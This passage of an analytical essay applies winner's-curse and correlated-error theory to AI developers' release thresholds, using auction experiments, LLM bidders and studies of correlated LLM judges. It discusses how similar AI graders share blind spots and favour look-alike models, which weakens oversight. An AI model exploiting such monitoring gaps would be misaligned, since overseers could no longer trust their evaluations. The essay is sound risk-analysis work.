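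| Signal | Equilibrium rule, 2x | Cursed rule, x + 2.5 | Inexperienced bidders, 1.13x + 2.64 | Experienced bidders, 1.34x + 1.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 3.77 | 3.33 |
| 2.5 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.47 | 5.34 |
| 4 | 8.00 | 6.50 | 7.16 | 7.35 |

The data for inexperienced bidders clearly reject the equilibrium rule but not the cursed rule (p = 0.21). The data for experienced bidders reject both, though the estimated rule is still closer to the cursed one.

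Cursed bidders in this auction bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones, but they do not lose money on average. If both bidders follow the cursed rule, the winner makes an average profit of 0.50, compared with 1.00 in equilibrium and only 0.10 under the inexperienced bidders' rule. The positive profit agrees with Eyster and Rabin's result that, under a symmetry assumption, cursed bidding makes the average winning bid exceed the prize's average value only if there are at least four bidders. The absence of losses in a small group is therefore weak evidence that its members reason correctly.

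A related experiment by Holt and Sherman also produced bids that were too low. A buyer makes one offer for a company that is worth 50% more to the buyer than to its owner, and only the owner knows its value. A higher offer makes a sale more likely and also persuades owners of more valuable companies to sell, but a cursed buyer overlooks the second effect. When the company was worth between $1.50 and $6.00 to the owner, the best offer was $3.00 and the cursed offer was $3.56. When it was worth between $0.50 and $1.00, the best offer was $1.00 and the cursed offer was $0.81. Buyers offered too much in the first case and too little in the second, as the theory predicted, though their errors were slightly larger than predicted. Excitement about winning could explain only the high offers.

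### Why winning is hard to reason about

Cursed equilibrium assumes that people know how others usually behave. Cohen and Li point out that anyone with enough experience to know this should also have noticed their own losses. They therefore drop the assumption, keep only the mistake, and still derive the rule x + 2.5 for the Avery and Kagel auction. These experiments cannot distinguish the two theories, but Cohen and Li's can explain how people behave when they face a decision for the first time.

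People may fall for the winner's curse even when no one else is involved. Charness and Levin replaced a company's seller with a card that the bidder turned over, and participants still offered too much. Most of the overbidding disappeared when they presented a simplified version as an explicit choice between lotteries. So part of the difficulty is reasoning about an event that has not yet happened, such as winning.

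Cohen and Li (2022), in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*, build a theory on this distinction. In their theory, players learn from actions they observe but neglect what a hypothetical event would reveal. This fits evidence that bidders suffer less from the curse in English auctions, where they can see rivals drop out. Beginners in Kagel's English auctions still lost money, but less than in sealed-bid auctions. With seven bidders and ε = $12, the average loss was $1.80, compared with $3.75 in sealed-bid auctions.

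How much winners lose also depends on the form of the uncertainty. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, had groups of four students bid for lottery tickets. Bidders in one version knew only a ticket's chance of paying out, and in the other only the amount it would pay. The two versions were mathematically equivalent, but winners lost an average of 24.04 credits (about $4) when the amount was uncertain and 10.04 credits when the chance was uncertain.

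Students who priced the same tickets outside an auction valued both kinds at close to their expected payoff. Competition made them overestimate the uncertain amounts but not the uncertain chances. In the auctions with uncertain chances, the highest bidder was less likely to hold the highest signal, so winning was weaker evidence of having overestimated the ticket's value. The difference therefore does not show that people reason better about winning when they think in probabilities.

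### Language models as bidders

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran similar auctions with language models and last revised their results in September 2026. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before it answers. They varied the number of bidders in common-value auctions only for GPT-4o:

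| Bidders | Winner's average profit, first-price | Winners who made a profit, first-price | Winner's average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

The losses grew with the number of bidders, as they do with people. Shah and colleagues compare them with human losses of $1.68 and $3.68, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's original experiment. But in Kagel's survey those figures come from the auctions with an insider, so the comparison is not like for like.

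GPT-5-mini's results separate skill at auctions from skill at the inference that a common value requires. In first-price auctions, its bids differed from the equilibrium by only 0.1% when values were private, but its measured error was 30% when the value was common. That error was about half that of the three larger models without extended reasoning.

The 30% figure is hard to interpret. The prize was worth between 20 and 29, while signals could be off by as much as 20. The usual formula for equilibrium bids applies only to signals at least 20 above the bottom of the value range and 20 below the top, and no signal here meets that condition. A bidder that knew the range could also have ignored its signal, bid 20 and never lost money. Some of the error could therefore come from poor use of prior knowledge, in addition to any failure to account for what winning reveals.

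Every bidder in a given auction was a copy of the same model. Their signals had independent errors, but they shared any flaw in the model's reasoning. A mix of models might behave differently.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* reports a similar pattern for ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions. Both shaded their bids somewhat but still suffered from the winner's curse when valuations were high. The newest model Shah and colleagues tested dates from August 2025, more than a year before GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether current models make the same mistake.

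### Oil companies compared with laboratory bidders

Oil companies seem to have done better than laboratory beginners. Most large offshore bidders allowed for what winning implied about a tract's value. Drainage tracts are a harder test because companies with neighbouring tracts had inside knowledge. According to *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder*, the outsiders' bids were almost unrelated to the value of these tracts after accounting for public information. Yet the outsiders roughly broke even, unlike the inexperienced students who bid against an insider.

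This may reflect learning, since an oil company bids on many tracts and eventually discovers what each contained. Kagel doubts that such learning is quick. Feedback is weaker than in the laboratory, and staff may move on before anyone knows whether their bids were profitable. A geologist at a large oil company told him that the company won few auctions after its bidding department started to cut bids further below the geologists' estimates. The geologists, who wanted to drill, then raised their estimates.

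People have also reported a winner's curse in bidding for book rights, baseball players, companies and property. As with the early offshore evidence, low returns in these cases can have other causes.

### Counting a source twice

Someone who fully understands what winning reveals can still misjudge several reports that rest on one source by treating them as independent. This error is called correlation neglect. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), an experiment without an auction.

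Participants estimated an unknown number. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and unbiased estimate of it. Participants saw A's estimate directly and three messages giving the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. They knew how the messages were calculated, so they could work out the four original estimates and average them.

Suppose the true number is 100, A's estimate is 180 and the other three are exactly right. The participant sees 180, 140, 140 and 140. Working backwards to the original four estimates and averaging them gives 120. Averaging the four figures the participant sees gives 150, because A's error enters all of them. This gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4.

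Enke and Zimmermann found that many participants neglected the overlap, while others handled it well. Most had the mathematical skill to solve the problem but approached it in the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the overlap and to the original estimates improved their answers considerably. Participants had a complete description of who had copied from whom, so people who have to discover the overlap for themselves presumably do worse.

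People do not always double-count information. In the English auctions, each exit price already reflected the exits before it, so averaging all the prices would have overweighted the earliest signals. Kagel reports that bidders instead combined their own signal with the latest exit price, giving that price more weight as more rivals left. The result resembles a simple average of all the signals revealed so far. This rule is natural, and bidders may have used it without thinking about the overlap.

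### Two separate corrections

A cursed bidder overlooks the connection between its rivals' bids and the value of the prize, while a bidder with correlation neglect fails to account for correlated errors in its own sources.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Five bidders know almost nothing about a prize beforehand. Each has a private estimate, and all of them read two published reports that repeat the same source. The source and the private estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. A bidder should give the source and its own private estimate equal weight, but one that treats the reports as independent gives the source a weight of 2/3. In the table, a bidder that allows for selection subtracts the winner's average overestimate. All five bidders behave the same way.

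| How bidders count the source | Do they allow for selection? | Winner's average overestimate | Standard deviation of winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice | No | 0.39 | 0.70 |
| Once | No | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Twice | Yes | 0 | 0.70 |
| Once | Yes | 0 | 0.60 |

Allowing for selection removes the average overestimate, but bidders still give the source too much weight. Counting the source correctly makes the winner's error less variable, but if bidders still ignore selection, it raises the average overestimate from 0.39 to 0.58, because they now give more weight to their private estimates, which are the only thing they disagree about. The winner's root-mean-square error also rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.84.

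The contrast is greater with more repetition. If ten reports repeat the source and bidders count all ten, the winner overestimates by only 0.11 on average, but the standard deviation of the winner's error is 0.91. The bidders nearly agree, and almost all of the remaining error comes from the one source.

Experience is also likely to correct the neglect of selection before it corrects double counting. A bidder that ignores selection loses money on average and can lower its bids until the losses stop. If each auction has a new source, a bidder that double counts overestimates the prize as often as it underestimates it, so average profits would not reveal the mistake. To find it, the bidder would have to check whether the prize tends to be worth less than expected after favourable reports and more than expected after unfavourable ones.

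## What the results imply for developers whose risk signals share sources

A developer with a finished AI system only has to choose a release threshold, the lowest signal at which it will release the system. This is simpler than a bidder's choice of how much to shade a bid. Commercial motives aside, the developer should want the threshold that gives the best outcome for everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues solve this problem for independent errors. The figures below for shared errors are new calculations from the shared-error model unless a source is named.

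### How often naive developers release a harmful system

Suppose that N developers could each release a system whose true net value V is negative, and that each does so if its own signal is above zero. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the errors, a developer holds back with probability F(−V). With independent errors, the probability that at least one of them releases the system is

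1 − F(−V)^N.

For V = −1 and normal errors with σ = 1, a lone developer releases the system 16% of the time. The chance that at least one developer releases it is about 50% with four developers and 58% with five.

The next table shows what happens to five naive developers when they share part of their error but each is as accurate as before. The third column assumes that they vote and release only if a majority of their signals are above zero.

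| Error correlation ρ | At least one releases | A majority favours release | All five release | Average number releasing, if any do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.015 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 5 |

Each developer releases the system with probability 0.16 in every row, so the average number of releases is always 0.79. Correlation makes these releases happen together on fewer occasions. For normally distributed errors of a given size, correlation can only lower the chance that at least one developer releases a harmful system, whatever the value of V or the number of developers.

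With independent errors, a majority vote cuts the risk from 58% to 3%, but this advantage shrinks as ρ rises and disappears at ρ = 1. The last column also matters because, when errors are independent, a harmful release usually leaves three or four developers who think it was a mistake and can say so. At ρ = 1, no developers are left who think so, and there are five systems to withdraw instead of one or two.

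These results change if a shared error is added to the private errors instead of replacing part of them, which could happen if a new kind of system distorts every developer's tests. The table compares the two cases for five naive developers. In the last column, the private and shared errors each have a variance of 1.

| True value of the system | Private errors only | Half the error becomes shared | A shared error comes on top |
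|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| −2 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| −3 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.065 |

For a mildly harmful system, the shared error makes little difference, because private errors alone are often enough to cause a release and the shared error is as likely to be unfavourable as favourable. For a very harmful system, it raises the risk of release almost tenfold. Private errors are rarely large enough to make such a system look good to any developer, but a moderately large shared error can bring all five signals close to zero, where an ordinary private error is enough to cause a release.

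### The best common threshold

Developers can reduce these risks by requiring a signal well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues assume that V has mean 0 and variance 1, that the errors are independent with variance 1, and that everyone uses the same threshold T. They choose T to maximize the average of V multiplied by the probability that at least one signal exceeds T. The best threshold is 0 for a lone developer, 0.54 for two developers and 1 for four.

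A short argument gives the condition behind these numbers. Raising T slightly changes the outcome only if the highest signal was just above T, so that one developer would have released the system and now nobody does. If such systems are good on average, T is already too high. If they are bad on average, T is too low. At the best threshold, their average value is therefore zero:

E[V | X₁ = T, all other signals below T] = 0.

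This is a special case of a formula in auction theory. Milgrom and Weber consider auctions with a reserve price r, the lowest price the seller will accept, and ask which bidders will take part. Their "screening level" is the lowest signal x for which

E[V | X₁ = x, all other signals below x] ≥ r.

A bidder whose signal is exactly at the screening level can win only if nobody else bids, and it then pays the reserve price r. A developer pays nothing to release a system, so its threshold is the screening level for r = 0. The formula for the screening level holds for affiliated signals, so it allows for shared errors. Affiliation also means that if a developer should release at one signal, it should release at any higher one.

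Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that if identical agents want the same outcome and cannot communicate, the best strategy for all of them to share is also an equilibrium. A developer would therefore gain nothing by using a different threshold while the others followed that strategy. The proof places no restriction on how the agents' observations are correlated, so the result still holds when they share errors. Armstrong notes, however, that the agents might do better still if they could take on different roles, for example by letting one of them decide.

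The naive rule is generally not an equilibrium. The blog post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explains why, using agents who each receive either a favourable or an unfavourable signal. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts. If the others follow the naive rule, their inaction means that all their signals were unfavourable, and one favourable signal cannot outweigh that. But if every agent reasoned this way and never acted, the others' inaction would be no evidence about their signals, and a favourable signal would again be a good reason to act. In equilibrium, agents with favourable signals therefore act only some of the time.

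The post's example has 15 agents, each right 75% of the time. In equilibrium, each agent acts on a favourable signal with a probability of about 15%. A harmful action then occurs 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone is naive and 2% under majority vote. Rational caution helps a lot here, but much less than communication does. The example assumes that the agents' errors are independent, which favours the vote.

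### Thresholds under shared errors

For two developers in the shared-error model with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1, the condition becomes

T = 2k φ(kT)/Φ(kT), where k = √[(1 − ρ)/(6 + 2ρ)],

with φ and Φ as before. The same condition can be solved numerically for five developers.

| Error correlation ρ | One developer | Two developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.54 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
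| 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

With two developers and independent errors, a signal of 0.54 alone gives an expected value of 0.27. Learning that the other developer's signal is lower reduces this by 0.27, to zero. At ρ = 0.9, the other developer's lower signal is much weaker evidence, because it mostly reflects a small difference in private errors. It reduces the expected value by only 0.09, so a signal of 0.18 is enough to keep that value from falling below zero. The thresholds fall roughly in proportion to √(1 − ρ), as does the winner's average overestimate in an auction. They approach zero as ρ nears 1, but only because μ = 0.

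A developer that expects its rival to be naive should be more cautious, like a bidder whose rivals shade their bids too little. A naive rival holds back only if its signal is below zero, which is worse news than a signal below 0.54. The developer's best threshold against one naive rival is 0.84 at ρ = 0, 0.60 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.27 at ρ = 0.9.

To show how much the right threshold is worth, the next table gives the average value that five developers achieve per system, counting a system that nobody releases as zero. In the last column, the developers pool their signals and release only if the joint estimate is positive. A lone developer would achieve 0.28, and one that knew V exactly would achieve 0.40.

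| Error correlation ρ | All five naive | Best common threshold | Pooled signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

When errors are independent, five developers do worse than one if they are naive and better than one if they are cautious. At ρ = 0.9, five signals contain little more information than one, so the choice between naivety and caution hardly matters. The best achievable result is also worse than with independent errors.

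Too much caution also leads to worse results. If five developers at ρ = 0.9 used the threshold for independent errors, 1.13, they would achieve only 0.25, less than if all were naive. A developer that knows its rivals use much the same evidence should not treat their reluctance as four independent signs of risk.

### Why agreement reassures less

The same reasoning applies when the other developers are favourable. Averaging N signals leaves, as before, an error variance of σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N], whereas averaging n independent signals leaves σ²/n. The N signals are therefore worth

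N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones, a figure that statisticians call the effective sample size. However large N becomes, it cannot exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, analysed dependent sources more generally and described the upper limits on their precision as "remarkably low".

Suppose that μ = −1, meaning that developers expect this kind of system to be harmful on average, and that τ = σ = 1. Five developers all report a signal of 0.8. Someone who sees all five reports should draw quite different conclusions depending on ρ:

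| Error correlation ρ | Five signals are worth | Upper limit for any number of signals | Expected value of a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | none | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.25 | −0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | −0.06 |

A single report of 0.8 gives an expected value of −0.10. If the errors are independent, four more reports of 0.8 raise the expected value to 0.50 and leave an 11% chance that the system is harmful. If the errors are correlated at ρ = 0.8, the same four reports raise it only to −0.02 and leave a 51% chance of harm. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of reports of 0.8 would raise the expected value only to zero.

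Researchers who use AI models as judges have also run into correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset the average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding similar judges could not have raised this above 2.6. The models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with the 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same accuracy.

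Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied the same formula to panels that chose the better of two responses. Ten judges based on small open-weight models were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Three much more accurate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had an error correlation of 0.56 and were worth only 1.4. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8, although the small models were right only 66% of the time on average.

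Effective sample size does not measure accuracy, however. The three-model panel reached the right verdict 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Hossain and colleagues also find that an average correlation can be misleading, because if a few judges share a weakness that the others lack, the measured average can fall even as the majority becomes less reliable. The shared-error model cannot represent this because it gives every pair of developers the same ρ. These experiments also do not measure how much companies' risk judgments overlap, which the next section discusses.

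### When unanimity is a warning

In the shared-error model, another favourable report adds less evidence as ρ rises but never counts against the system. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that such a report can count against the system if there is a small chance that every source has failed in the same way.

One of their examples is a police line-up. A witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and each witness then picks the suspect with a probability of 90%, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, three unanimous witnesses raise the probability of guilt to 94%, the highest that any number of unanimous witnesses can reach. With ten, it is only 59%, because a fair line-up would rarely produce so much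 agreement. If one of the ten failed to pick the suspect, it would be 82%.

Gunn and colleagues cite a precedent in ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant in a capital case went free if all the judges voted to convict.

For AI developers, a biased line-up would be like a safety test that almost any system can pass. Unanimous good results would then be less reassuring than good results with an exception, as long as the exception came from the same test and suggested it could detect danger.

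Similarly, if ρ is uncertain in the shared-error model, closer agreement among reports with the same average can lower the expected value of a release. Suppose again that μ = −1 and τ = σ = 1, that ρ is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9, and that five reports average 0.8. If the reports have a standard deviation of 1, which is typical for independent errors, ρ = 0.9 is practically impossible and the expected value of a release is 0.50. If their standard deviation is only 0.3, the probability that ρ = 0.9 rises to 96%, and the expected value falls to −0.04.

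This depends on knowing σ, because close agreement could be good news if the developers had simply become more accurate.

### Setting the threshold in two steps

A developer can work out its threshold by first asking what it would do if no one else could release the system. A lone developer should release if the expected value given its own signal is positive, which happens when the signal exceeds

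−μ × (total error variance)/τ².

Shared and private errors count equally in setting a developer's threshold, because both make its risk signal less reliable. The developer should then raise the threshold to allow for being the most optimistic developer. That correction depends mainly on the private errors, as in an auction.

The next table gives both steps for μ = −1 and τ = 1.

| Errors | Threshold for a lone developer | Threshold for each of two developers |
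|---|---|---|
| Private error only, with variance 1 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Half of that error is shared | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| Nine tenths of it is shared | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| A shared error with variance 1 comes on top | 2.00 | 2.27 |

Each developer's accuracy is the same across the first three rows, so only the second step changes. The extra caution falls from 0.26 to 0.15 as more of the error is shared, and it disappears as ρ nears 1, leaving a threshold of 1. The extra caution is smaller than in the examples with μ = 0 because both developers expect the system to be harmful. Each therefore expects the other to hold back, and learns less when it does.

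In the last row, the second step is 0.27, almost the same as the 0.26 in the first row, but the threshold is about 1 higher because every signal is less reliable. A developer that overlooked the shared error would use a threshold of 1.26 when it should use 2.27. It could easily make this mistake if it judged its accuracy by how closely its estimates matched its rivals'.

Shared errors therefore give a developer less reason for caution about being the most optimistic, but often more reason for caution about what all the developers believe. Whether they call for this second kind of caution depends on the sign of μ. If μ were 1 instead of −1, a lone developer's threshold would be −1 without the additional shared error and −2 with it, so less reliable signals would justify releasing more readily. This is because a developer with a less reliable signal relies more on its prior expectation. Two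 developers could agree on every test result and how far to trust it, yet set different thresholds because one expects a new system to be safe and the other expects it to be dangerous.

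## How far developers' risk signals are in fact shared

All the thresholds and probabilities above depend on ρ, but there does not seem to be a published estimate of ρ for AI developers' risk judgments. It can't be estimated from how often developers agree, since they may agree because they are right or because they share a mistake. The spread of their estimates reflects only their private errors. Measuring the shared error requires knowing how the system turned out.

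### Estimating ρ from forecasts and outcomes

Accounting researchers face the same problem with stock analysts, who all read a company's published accounts but also have sources of their own. Barron, Kim and colleagues (1998), in *Using Analysts' Forecasts to Measure Properties of Analysts' Information Environment*, solve it with two averages taken over many forecasts. D is the variance of the N analysts' forecasts around their mean, and SE is the squared error of that mean. Private errors partly cancel in the mean and contribute only D/N to SE. The shared error does not cancel, so its variance is SE − D/N. Adding D gives the variance of a single analyst's error, and the shared fraction is

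ρ = (SE − D/N) / (SE + (1 − 1/N)D).

The next table uses invented data. Four developers, each using only its own evidence, forecast how many serious incidents each of five systems will cause in its first year. A low forecast corresponds to a high signal, but reversing the sign of every forecast does not affect ρ.

| System | Dev. 1 | Dev. 2 | Dev. 3 | Dev. 4 | Actual incidents | Variance of forecasts | Squared error of mean forecast |
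|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 17 | 20 | 23 | 20 | 14 | 6 | 36 |
| b | 33 | 27 | 27 | 33 | 35 | 12 | 25 |
| c | 21 | 25 | 27 | 27 | 21 | 8 | 16 |
| d | 27 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 9 |
| e | 20 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 4 |

The last two columns, D and SE, average 8 and 18. Private errors account for 8/4 = 2 of the 18, which leaves a shared variance of 16. A single developer's error therefore has a variance of 16 + 8 = 24, and ρ is 16/24, or 0.67. Someone who saw only the forecasts could calculate the private variance of 8 but not the shared variance of 16.

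Five systems are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the errors are normal, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from 0.27 to 0.93. With 50 systems and the same averages, it would run from roughly 0.55 to 0.77. A single ρ can also hide differences between pairs. In the table, the errors of developers 2 and 3 have a correlation of 0.95, while developer 1's errors have a correlation of only 0.54 to 0.60 with the others'. Barron and colleagues assume that anything two analysts have in common is common to all of them. This assumption would fail if two developers used a tester that the others did not.

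The formula gives the ρ of the shared-error model only when it is applied to raw signals. An analyst's forecast is a best estimate, which already leans towards what everyone expected beforehand, and Barron and colleagues count that expectation as shared information. In the shared-error model with τ = σ = 1, applying the formula to developers' best estimates would give 0.50 when the true ρ is 0 and 0.95 when it is 0.9. To recover ρ, a researcher would first have to undo the weight that each developer gave to its prior expectation.

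A constant bias also changes the estimate of ρ, which would rise from 0.67 to 0.76 if every forecast in the table were three incidents lower. Barron and colleagues warn that analysts' optimism can distort the estimates unless researchers measure and remove it. But a bias that the developers don't know about misleads all of them together, so an estimate of how far they can be wrong together should include it.

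Byard, cited by Barron and colleagues, used the method on company earnings and found that private information accounted for 56% of the precision (the inverse of the variance) of analysts' information just before annual earnings announcements, up from 20% a year earlier. If the analysts were equally well informed, the shared fraction of their forecast errors fell from 0.80 to 0.44 over the year. ρ can therefore change a lot as forecasters gather their own evidence, and there may be no single figure for AI developers either.

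### Why the method is hard to apply to developers

Listed companies report their earnings regularly, and several analysts forecast each figure. A developer mostly assesses its own systems, so each system may have only one detailed forecast. Developers can read a rival's safety report before writing their own. Barron and colleagues discuss the same habit among analysts, known as herding, and leave open how much it distorts their measures.

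Outcomes are a bigger problem. Nobody observes what an unreleased system would have done. A system reaches the public only if some developer judged it safe enough, so the errors on released systems will lean towards optimism even if the errors on all systems average zero. A developer that foresees a danger may also add a safeguard that prevents it, which makes a correct forecast look like a false alarm. There are no outcomes to compare with forecasts of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a run of harmless releases is weak evidence about a rare disaster.

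Forecasts of test results would be easier to check. Before an outside test, several developers could each predict whether a model can break into a simulated company network. They would know the answer within weeks, and a few dozen such predictions would give a usable estimate of ρ. But that estimate would apply only to judgments of what models can do, which are one part of judging the harm from releasing them.

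### Shared testers and joint research

Without such data, the best available evidence is about how errors could spread. One channel is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that reports having studied more than 30 frontier systems over two years. AISI ran models from both Anthropic and OpenAI on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models later broke into a better-defended network in every completed run, and that the institute expects to test other laboratories' models. If a simulated network were harder to attack than real ones, every model tested on it would look less dangerous than it is, whichever company made it.

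Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both expanding their work with outside evaluators, although there are many questions about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An outside evaluator can also inherit a developer's errors. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. They could find flaws in its reasoning but had no separate evidence to check its facts, so their agreement with any particular fact would do little to confirm it.

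Rival developers' staff also do research together. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) has four authors from Apollo, which studies AI safety, and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. They propose a way to measure which training pressures make a trait, such as a misaligned one, more common in a model. If OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted the method and it missed an important pressure, they could make the same mistake. But co-authorship does not mean that either company relies on the method, and the paper attributes its broader judgments about risk to the Apollo authors.

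Developers may also respond differently to the same finding, or not respond at all. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of the 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. Some companies may have acted without saying so, or without crediting the evaluator. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every finding available to a developer changes its risk estimate.

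### Language models as graders

Two companies that write their safety tests separately could still share errors if both use language models to grade the results, because the graders might overlook the same dangerous answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. It uses the recorded answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a HuggingFace leaderboard, with more than 12,000 questions in each set.

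When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% of the time on HuggingFace. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time. On Helm, pairs from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than pairs from different companies. Accuracy made a larger difference. The researchers estimated from a regression that two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 74% if each model were one standard deviation more accurate.

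Another of their data sets comes closer to measuring ρ itself. Twenty models from five companies rated how well resumes matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with human ones. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. However, they acknowledge that such ratings are subjective. If the human rater was too harsh on a resume, every model would appear to have overrated it, which would raise the measured correlation. Checking developers' forecasts against a poor measure of harm would have the same effect.

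Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity as

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Suppose that two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would agree on about 65% of the questions by chance, and if they in fact agreed on 75%, their similarity would be 0.28. The published measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. As in the calculation with forecasts, agreement is informative only in combination with accuracy, which requires knowing the right answers.

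Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it, and the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. The relationship weakened but remained significant after they controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

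In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had developed them. If this trend has continued, today's graders share more errors than the graders in these studies, which date from early 2025 or before. But both studies measure models' errors, not companies' judgments. A company can have people check the grades, or can combine the grades with other kinds of evidence, so none of these figures, including the 0.65, can be used as the developers' ρ.

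### Evidence that judgments differ

Some of the evidence developers use remains private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. The company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals must therefore judge the same danger without that evidence, which should make the companies' errors less alike. But the redactions do not show how much the hidden evidence would have changed a rival's estimate.

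People can also read the same evidence differently, as oil companies did with shared seismic surveys. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of the report and other internal data, so this difference probably comes more from interpretation than from access. Two rival developers could differ more or less than a developer and its reviewer.

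Employees' public risk estimates are harder to use. People at one company can disagree, as they did at OpenAI before it released GPT-6 Astra, and a release depends on the company's decision rather than on one employee's opinion. Estimates from employees of two rival companies would indicate a difference between the companies only if they differed by more than colleagues' estimates usually do. Employees may also define catastrophe differently or have different time periods in mind.

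Expert surveys have similar problems, even when they ask everyone the same question. Widely scattered answers would suggest large private errors among the experts, but developers' staff might have more of their reading in common than the experts do. The scatter also sets no upper limit on the shared error. In the invented table, changing the variance of the shared error from 16 to 0 or 72 would leave the forecasts just as far apart, but ρ would become 0 or 0.9, respectively.

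## Where releasing an AI system differs from bidding

In the threshold model, a developer asks what its system is worth given that every other developer has held back. This question comes from auction theory, and some of its assumptions fit oil leases better than AI systems. If those assumptions fail, this may be the wrong question, or a developer may have little reason to act on the answer.

### Several developers can release

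An auction has one winner, but one developer's release does not stop others from releasing similar systems. The threshold model counts the net value V once, however many developers release, which suits a danger that a single release is enough to cause. If every release added V again, each would have the same effect whatever the other developers did. A developer would then have no reason to assume that the others had held back, and would not need to correct for selection.

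Suppose two developers have independent errors, with μ = 0 and τ = σ = 1. If a second release adds nothing, the best common threshold is 0.54, as before. If it adds half of V, the threshold falls to 0.21. If it adds all of V, the threshold is zero, the same as for a lone developer.

Correlation also has a different effect here than in bidding. Naive developers release the same number of systems on average at every ρ, so if harm is proportional to that number, shared errors don't change the average harm. But they bunch the releases together, which is worse if a government could contain one dangerous system but not five. Shared errors also make it less likely that any harmful release happens, but this is reassuring only if the first release does most of the damage.

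### A release has no price

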